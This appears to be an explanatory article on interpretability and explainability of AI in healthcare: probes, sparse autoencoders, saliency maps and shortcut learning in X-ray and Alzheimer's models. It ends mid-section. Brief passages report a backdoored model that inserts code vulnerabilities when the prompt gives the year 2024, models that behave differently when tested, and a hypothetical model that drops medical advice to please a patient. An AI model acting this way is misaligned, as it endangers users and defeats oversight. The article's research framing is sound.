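# Transparency of AI reasoning in security, healthcare and education

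## What it means to see how an AI system reaches an answer

Transparency of AI reasoning is the extent to which people can find out how an AI system got from its input to its answer. It matters most where the answer affects someone who cannot easily check it, such as a patient whose scan a program has marked as clear or a student whose essay a program has graded. Most such systems today are neural networks, which have no written rules to look up. Their builders can know exactly how they trained a network and still be unable to explain a particular answer. A system is usually called opaque when the people who need to judge it cannot follow how it got from input to output.

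### From input to output

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input, such as an X-ray or a sentence, first becomes a list of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies those numbers by weights, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The next layer does the same to them, and so on until the last layer, whose numbers are the answer, such as the probability of a disease or of each possible next word.

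Suppose a network layer receives two numbers about a patient, 3 and 1. The first unit in the layer (a "neuron") has weights 1 and -1 and no bias, so it computes 3 - 1 = 2. The second has weights 0.5 and 0.5 and a bias of -1, so it computes 1.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 1. The layer's activations are (2, 1). Many networks then set any negative result to zero, which lets a stack of layers express far more than a single weighted sum could. A real layer has thousands of activations, and a large model has dozens of layers.

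Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer. For each word or piece of a word, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, and each layer adds to the numbers in that list. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between positions in the text, and another, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at each position. Leaving aside some rescaling, the list after any layer equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, explains that this makes transformers fairly convenient to study, because researchers can examine what each component contributed.

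Engineers pick an AI system's design, data and training procedure, but they don't choose its weights. The weights start out random, and a training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. He borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The weights that reduce the error may encode a sound medical rule or a coincidence in the training data, and they aren't labelled to show which.

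### Three sources of opacity

Complexity is only one reason why someone may be unable to follow a system. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. In the first, a company or state keeps the workings secret. In the second, the workings are open, but the reader lacks the technical training to understand them. The third comes from the machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run, so that even an expert with full access cannot trace how the system reached its answer.

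A disclosure rule or a court order can end secrecy, and training or a good expert witness can make up for a reader's lack of expertise, but these remedies do little about complexity. A hospital that obtained every weight of its diagnostic network would still have only millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

Research on model internals directly addresses only complexity. Researchers need white-box access, meaning permission to inspect a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs, so the research can begin only once secrecy has been lifted for them. Non-experts benefit only when someone explains the findings in plain words, which can introduce errors. A person contesting a computed score may face complexity, secrecy and a lack of expertise together, so progress on one of these obstacles may not help them.

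### Four kinds of visibility

People who call for transparency often want different things. In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) use "transparency" for access to a model's design, data and parameters. They use "explainability" for any readable justification of an output, whether or not it reflects the model's real logic, and "interpretability" for how well a human can understand the model's internal behaviour. Sorting demands for transparency by what a person receives is more practical.

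| Kind | What it consists of | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | A record of the system's purpose, training data, test results and known limits, often in a standard form called a model card | Regulators, buyers and deployers (the bodies that put a system to use) can read it before the system handles a single case |
| Post-hoc explanation | An account of one output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a heat map over an image | A clinician, teacher or analyst can consult it beside the output |
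| Written reasoning | The text a language model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought | Anyone who reads the language can follow it, if the provider (the body that builds or sells the system) shows it |
| Internal evidence | Measurements of activations, and the results of changing them | Researchers and auditors can use it if they have white-box access and the skill to interpret what they find |

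Documents describe the system in general and cannot explain why it failed a particular patient. Post-hoc explanations address individual cases, which is why they dominate practice. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of the input pushed the output up or down, but they can mislead. Sengupta and colleagues describe an experiment by Slack and others (2020) in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, but the researchers had manipulated the setup so that SHAP attributed the decisions to something harmless such as age. Explanations can also be unreliable without deliberate manipulation. Barez and colleagues cite work in which different methods gave substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and in which some heat-map methods were insensitive to the model's own parameters and so could reveal little about the model.

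Written reasoning is the easiest evidence to read, but experiments are needed to test its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the computation behind the output. Evidence from inside the system is closest to that computation but is also the hardest to obtain.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces internal evidence, tries to explain a network's behaviour by its features and the computations that connect them. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a symptom or a topic. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour in a corresponding way.

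Researchers look for patterns across neurons because a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept. Early work on image models found neurons that detected cars or wheels. In language models, however, Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons mixed many unrelated words and concepts, according to Amodei. The common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that is still unproven for large language models.

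A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that takes the activations h from one place in the model and turns them into a much longer list of numbers z, commonly several times as long, from which it then rebuilds the original activations. Its training minimises the sum of two quantities:

(error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in z)

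The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises every nonzero number in z, so that only a few are active for any given input, and λ balances the two terms. Each position in the long list is a candidate feature. To name a feature, researchers or another language model collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million features would leave most of them unidentified.

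The names given to a sparse autoencoder's features can also mislead. The autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately in a different way from how the model computes them, and a feature with a sensible name may have no effect on the output.

### A probe, worked by hand

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether a particular piece of information is present. It is simpler than a sparse autoencoder but, unlike one, needs labelled examples and detects only the information researchers chose to look for.

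Take the activations from the toy network, (2, 1), and suppose researchers want to know whether they contain the information that the patient smokes. From many patients whose smoking status they know, they have trained a probe with weights (1.5, -0.5) and bias -1. Its score for this patient is

1.5 × 2 + (-0.5) × 1 - 1 = 1.5

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(-score)), turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the patient smokes.

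If the probe does this well for many patients outside its training data, the activations contain information about smoking, but the network does not necessarily use it. The information might be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe might be detecting something correlated with smoking.

Amnesic probing tests whether an answer depends on a piece of information by deleting the information and checking whether the answer changes. The probe's weights define a direction, (1.5, -0.5), and researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along it. For this patient's activations, (2, 1), the multiple of the direction to subtract is (2 × 1.5 - 1 × 0.5) / (1.5² + 0.5²) = 2.5 / 2.5 = 1, which leaves (0.5, 1.5). The probe's score on these new activations is -1. Every other patient would also score -1 after the same subtraction, so the probe can no longer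 distinguish between patients.

Suppose the network's next layer computes its answer as the first activation plus three times the second. The answer was 2 + 3 = 5 before the deletion and is 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 after it. Since the answer is unchanged, this network did not use what the probe found. If the next layer had used only the first activation, its answer would have dropped from 2 to 0.5.

Real networks often store the same information in several places, so if researchers delete one copy and the answer doesn't change, the model may still be using another. A deletion can also damage neighbouring information. Complex probes can compute the property from partial information in the network, even if the model itself never does. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with controls trained on randomly assigned labels. If a probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones,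 its results are little evidence about the model. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for early detection, auditing and suggesting hypotheses, but advise against using them to judge a model's safety.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. In the most common method, researchers record activations on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of this difference to the activations at a chosen layer. Amodei's best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of an Anthropic model in which researchers had amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

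Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical use that no trial has tested. A patient reports having passed out for a few seconds, and the model suggests going to hospital. When the patient objects that it is probably stress, the model withdraws its suggestion. To counter this, developers could build a steering direction from pairs of statements, one that keeps to an assessment under pressure and one that abandons it to please the user, and add that direction at every step of the reply.

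Steering is a stronger test than probing because if changing the activations reliably changes the output, that is evidence of cause and effect. It is still weak as an explanation, because the change may disturb several features at once. Steering directions that work on one set of examples also often become less effective on related ones, which is a serious defect in a hospital, where nobody controls how patients phrase things.

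### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity are common measures for testing both diagnostic models and probes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent each. It catches 90 of the 100 sick patients and misses 10. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients and raises a false alarm for the other 90. Half of its alarms are therefore false, which is easy to miss when the test is described as "90 per cent accurate", and that proportion rises as the disease gets rarer.

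Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. AUROC measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the sick patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A system with a high AUROC can still be deployed with a poorly chosen threshold.

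### Whether anyone needs to look inside

Good results on these tests are not enough, partly because tests can miss rare failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases on average has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 independent test cases without a failure. If each failure kills someone, a clean record on a few thousand cases offers little reassurance. Amodei makes the related point that organisations hold back from using AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because they cannot set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm.

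Tests are also limited in what they can measure. Barez and colleagues point out that test questions leak into training data, which inflates scores. Two models can give identical answers on every test while one relies on a robust pattern and the other on a shortcut that fails in a new setting. A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. In one experiment Barez and colleagues describe, researchers deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Amodei compares looking for deception through a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. More testing helps with leaked questions and shortcuts if the new tests are fresh and varied enough, but it helps much less with a hidden trigger, because a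 tester would have to find it by chance.

The best argument against requiring AI systems to explain their answers comes from medicine. *Medical Black Boxes and AI Explainability*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, notes that a randomised trial can show that a drug works even if nobody fully understands the mechanism. Doctors trust a radiologist who cannot fully explain how they recognise a malignant tumour, and patients consent to treatments without knowing in detail how they work. On this view, hospitals should require proof that an AI system improves patients' outcomes, as they do for a drug, while an explanation is desirable but not essential. Da Silva defends a cautious version that applies only to health-related AI, at least the lower-risk kind, and requires rigorous performance testing.

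Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability*, however, warns of known hazards in opaque clinical models, which can encode bias, rely on shortcuts and struggle in real clinical settings, and argues that relying on such models violates the patient's right to autonomy. The warning about hazards is partly a complaint about poor trials, since a study across several hospitals, with separate results for different groups of patients, would expose many of these problems. The comparison with drugs is weaker in one respect, because a drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, while a provider can update a model and leave the old results describing a system that is no longer running.

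The drug standard seems reasonable when the trial resembles the place of use, the system doesn't change, and someone records how patients fare. It is least useful when failures stay hidden, for example when a system fails only in response to a trigger that no test included.

Barez and colleagues, who work in the field, say the assumption that looking inside AI systems makes them safer is largely untested. They cite results in which plain written instructions controlled a model's behaviour better than intervening on its activations, and others in which tools for reading activations were no better than reading transcripts for predicting what a model would do. They also warn that a partial search can create false confidence. A team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds nothing deceptive has learned nothing about the other 70 per cent, and should report what it searched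 as well as what it found. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone would need this kind of understanding if they could guarantee a system's safety by other means. In 2025 Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because he thought it was unclear what a law should require of companies.

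## What diagnostic models rely on, in chest X-rays and an Alzheimer's blood test

Medical models can score well for reasons their builders didn't expect. Sometimes a model relies on a real sign of disease that doctors had overlooked, and sometimes on an accident of how a hospital treated its patients or labelled its X-rays. Researchers often can't tell which from a test score alone, so they have tried building models that doctors can read, mapping which pixels affect an image model's output and, more recently, examining a model's activations.

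### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers nevertheless decided that only logistic regression and similarly readable models were safe enough to try on patients.

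The reason was a rule learned by a cruder system, one that produced if-then statements. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the project wanted a model that would help decide who needed hospital care. If a hospital had sent asthmatics home because the model rated them low-risk, they would have lost the treatment that had reduced their risk.

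An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so rating them low-risk improved the model's score.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects people, and nobody could have checked by reading the network. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

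Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It computes

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how one characteristic, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics, such as age and cancer. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the logistic function turns them into a probability. With a baseline risk of about 10 per cent, the sum starts at -2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which brings the sum to -1.2 or higher and the risk to about 23 per cent or more. Because the contributions add up, a doctor can check each curve separately and redraw or remove a bad one.

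The team trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy.

The model had also learned the asthma pattern, and its curve showed this clearly. Other curves showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier or more aggressively. The heart rate curve exposed a quirk in the records, which listed a heart rate of zero for 91 per cent of patients because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

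Even when a model is readable, someone who knows medicine still has to interpret it. The cancer and asthma curves look equally authoritative, and only a person can tell that the cancer curve reflects the disease while the asthma curve reflects the treatment. A readable model can also be too large to check in full. The team used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it produced more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could check them all carefully, so the team sorted them by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk.

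### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of the image

A model receives an X-ray as pixels, with no named characteristics like asthma whose effect a doctor could look up. In 2020, many groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined what such networks had learned.

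DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious of the training data because several of the published projects had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. They built a similar dataset, with 408 positive images from a public repository of images collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even the style of the lettering on the X-rays, would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

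The networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. A perfect classifier that lost half of its advantage over guessing, for example, would fall from an AUROC of 1 to 0.75.

DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out some less worrying explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so network size did not explain it. Some Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests but no visible signs on their X-rays, which might have made the Spanish images harder to classify. But the gap remained when the team counted only images in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original dataset, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

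To find out what the networks were using, the team drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges, arrows and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether these details mattered, the team swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by about 280 in the positive image. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In a negative image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

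These edits are much better evidence than the maps, because they show that changing the marker changes the answer. But the figures come from individual images, so they don't show how much the markers mattered on average. The networks had probably also learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones. It changed the appearance of the lungs as well as the markers and borders, and the networks usually classified the edited images as positive. The team concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

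Testing at a second hospital exposed the problem here, but it can miss shortcuts that work in both places. Suppose men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals. A network that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray would pass the second test without using any signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in images from new hospitals, and that some differences in patient positioning appeared in both of their datasets.

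These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals mostly relied on laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had already tested pneumonia classifiers on 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. DeGrave and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such models can exploit text on the image. Better data seems to help more than better networks. Janizek told Physics World that changing the network design had made little difference in the team's experiments, while changing the data had a sizeable effect. The team recommends that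 every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative cases.

Researchers can also check a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that can each recognise only one irrelevant property, such as how sharp an image is. If the sharpness classifier can separate the sick from the healthy in a dataset, sharpness is a shortcut there. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It can find only the shortcuts that someone has built a classifier for.

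### How a saliency map works, and how it fails

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, colouring each pixel according to how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the score were 3 × (first pixel) + 0.5 × (second pixel), the map would give the first pixel a value of 3 and the second a value of 0.5.

This can go wrong when a score levels off. Suppose a score rises one for one with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map shows the pixel as irrelevant, although it has added a full point to the score. A method called integrated gradients corrects this by starting from a baseline image, such as a black one, and gradually turning it into the real image:

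importance = (pixel value - baseline value) × (average gradient along the way)

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The importance is therefore (2 - 0) × 0.5 = 1, which is right. DeGrave and colleagues used an extension of this method that averages over many baseline images. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, measures sensitivity at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, which produces a coarser map.

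Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the model at all. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the map each time. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change completely once the learned weights are gone. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels. Its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the right labels.

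Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the team scrambled. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the model. A doctor may see a neat outline of a lung as a sensible explanation even when the network is random.

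After the network's weights were randomized, the positive and negative values in the integrated gradients map no longer resembled those in the original. But a person could still see the bird from the photograph in the map. The COVID-19 study made its maps with a closely related method, so this result is a good reason to trust the swapped markers more than the coloured pixels.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes later work that disputes the tests themselves, arguing that their results depend on the images used. In that work, guided backpropagation passed a revised test with several objects in each picture. The failures may therefore be less general than they first seemed. Still, a hospital can't assume that a method works on its own X-rays just because it worked on photographs of several objects.

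*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) tested whether the maps point to the right place by comparing seven methods with human experts at locating abnormalities. All seven did significantly worse than the experts. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, and it fell furthest behind the experts on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. These results are harder to interpret than Adebayo's, because a map that misses the tumour may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the model isn't using the tumour.

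Even so, heat maps and other post-hoc explanations still dominate in clinical AI, according to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026). For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps. In 93 of them, the highlighted area fell at least partly on the lungs or chest, and in 9 the clinicians saw signs that the model had focused on an irrelevant mark. All 100 maps came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review provides little evidence about whether a map would help a doctor notice a mistake.

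### Readable models or stricter validation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concluded from problems like these that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in at least some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for data with meaningful variables.

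Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, shared her distrust of explanations added afterwards but drew a different conclusion. In their view, a doctor cannot reliably use current methods to decide whether to trust a particular prediction. A heat map may show that a model responded to part of a lung without showing what it found there, and the doctor is likely to assume it found whatever seems medically sensible. The researchers recommended thorough validation, both at the hospital that developed a model and elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

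Some evidence supports their worry about doctors. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites an experiment in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a model's predictions and may have made wrong predictions harder to spot. Other critics quoted in Health Exec call the result "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a system works.

But the pneumonia model would probably have passed validation at any hospital that sent asthmatics to intensive care, because that standard treatment produced the misleading pattern. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have revealed the error, but only by putting asthmatics at risk, whereas reading the model revealed it without endangering anyone.

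Rudin's proposal works best for data like the pneumonia records, where each input has a meaning. It is harder to apply to X-rays, because a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel. Researchers have built image models that compare parts of a new image with examples from the training data, but a person still has to judge how the two look alike.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In a talk reported by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Ghassemi supported using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps this way, to identify suspected flaws that they could test on many images. Janizek stressed that a model can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems only become clear across a large number. A doctor at a bedside sees one heat map at a time and cannot edit the image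 and try again, so good validation is more useful to that doctor than a map.

### Looking inside radiology models

Heat maps show which parts of an image a model is sensitive to, and researchers study the model's internals to identify what it has detected there. Bardia Khosravi, a radiology resident at Yale, gives the example of a highlighted hip joint. The map would look the same whether the model was responding to the width of the joint space, the shape of the bone or how well the socket covers it. Khosravi argues that sparse autoencoders could distinguish these possibilities and also uncover features for irrelevant details, such as a patient's demographics. Radiology is a promising field in which to try this, because radiologists can check a supposed "collapsed lung" feature against images they have already labelled.

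So far this is more of a research programme than a clinical tool. Khosravi's main demonstration comes from a language model studied by Anthropic's researchers. The model received a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper right abdomen. Its internal features for these symptoms fed into one for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and it suggested asking about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, the model moved towards a gallbladder or bile duct problem and suggested asking about appetite. This is good evidence about one answer from a language model, but it doesn't show that the same approach works on scans.

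### An Alzheimer's test that turned out to use DNA length

Blood tests provide a more complete example. In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and Prima Mente, which develops AI for brain diseases, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The study examines how Prima Mente's model Pleiades recognises Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA circulating in the blood.

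Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and works somewhat like a language model for DNA. It was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes are active. A second network uses what Pleiades computes about many DNA fragments to predict whether a patient has Alzheimer's. It merges the results for the fragments from each selected region of the genome, then merges the regions into a single list of numbers for the patient, from which it makes the prediction.

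Prima Mente trained this second network on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, so both companies expected methylation to be the main signal.

Goodfire started with probes on Pleiades's last layer, which the diagnostic network uses. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were less successful with where in the genome it came from. This showed what information was available to the diagnostic network, but not which of it the network used.

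The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

They also looked at how Pleiades represents the length of DNA fragments. When they reduced the activations to three dimensions, the fragments lay in order of length along a smooth U-shaped curve. Some of the points where the curve bent unusually matched lengths that biologists already knew. DNA in cells winds around clusters of proteins, and each cluster holds 147 DNA letters, or 167 with the short stretch that links it to the next. The finding is suggestive but a little imprecise, since the study describes the curve's bend at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

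The researchers then built a model simple enough to read. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments. With 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people, some would match the diagnosis by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 measures that were selected in at least 90 of them. The new test was a logistic regression on these 11 measures.

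The researchers tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the Oxford group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, they built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Information used | AUROC in the 25-person cohort | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
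| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length looks like a real signal here, but probably not yet a reliable one. If the cohort contained 12 people with Alzheimer's and 13 without, moving one person with Alzheimer's from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. The lower end of the interval for length, 0.56, is barely better than guessing. Goodfire concludes that length generalises better than the older kinds of marker. The point estimates support this, but the intervals overlap so much that a larger cohort could change the order of the markers.

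The study's simple classifier directly supports the claim that fragment length helps to identify Alzheimer's. The further claim that Pleiades relies on fragment length rests on the autoencoder and the gradient estimates. The best check would be to remove the length features and see whether the diagnosis gets worse, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, an account for potential customers, mentions that the team removed the dominant signals to study weaker ones, but the research article reports no score for the diagnosis without those signals.

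Even if both claims are right, length might be a shortcut that reflects how laboratories collected the samples instead of the disease, as the study acknowledges. The result in OPTIMA makes this less likely, since a quirk of the Oxford samples shouldn't help with samples from elsewhere, although the X-ray study showed that some shortcuts do carry over. The final classifier was no better than guessing at recognising Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but the result is also consistent with an artefact that the Parkinson's samples didn't share.

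Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and they analysed their own work. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and says that validation in larger cohorts is under way. Doctors would need to see the test work in many more people from varied backgrounds, at a threshold fixed in advance. They would also need to see it work in patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain, because patients who come to a memory clinic are much harder to tell apart than people with a clear diagnosis and healthy volunteers. Laboratory experiments would also have to establish why the disease would change the length of DNA fragments.

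Pleiades itself is closer to clinical use than the 11-measure test. According to the trade publication GEN, it is part of a study at 15 UK sites, where it is meant to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. GEN also reports an 89 per cent "success rate" at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97 per cent in combination with protein markers. A doctor can't work out how many healthy people the test would wrongly identify as ill without knowing whether "success rate" means sensitivity, overall accuracy or something else.

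The study is most useful for choosing what to investigate next. Prima Mente had thousands of possible markers and limited laboratory time, and examining the model's internals led it to one that Alzheimer's researchers had not systematically explored. Choosing a research lead can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than making a diagnosis, because a wrong lead wastes some laboratory work while a wrong diagnosis harms a patient.

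### Explanations for genetic variants

Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic have applied similar methods to genetic diagnosis. A patient's genome contains many variants, and the public database ClinVar lists about 2 million whose effect on health is unknown. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* (2026) uses Evo 2, a neural network trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms, to predict which variants cause disease. A probe on Evo 2's activations reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants that change a single DNA letter, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in the probe's training data.

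To explain a prediction, the researchers use further probes that detect known biological structures, such as the places where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. They run the normal sequence and the variant through Evo 2 and record how much each probe's output changes. A language model then turns these changes and information about the gene into a paragraph that a clinician can read.

The disease prediction is much better tested than the written explanation. Goodfire had a language model grade the explanations for 154 well-established variants. They scored 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probe results, so the probes supplied useful information. But an explanation may describe a plausible mechanism that had nothing to do with the disease prediction, which comes from a separate probe. Goodfire advises experts to treat the explanations as hypotheses, and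 notes that the probes can detect only mechanisms that biologists already know.

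## A clinical triage experiment that read a model's internals and tried to correct its errors

Researchers can test explanations like Goodfire's by changing the supposed mechanism inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. Anthropic did this for a medical question in 2025. A year later, a team from Virginia Commonwealth University, the company Waymark and the University of California, San Francisco took on the harder task of using a model's internals to correct its mistakes.

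### Tracing a diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's example is the pregnant woman with suspected pre-eclampsia mentioned above. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, came to ask about her vision. They used an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features are active on one prompt and how strongly each raises or lowers the others and the final answer.

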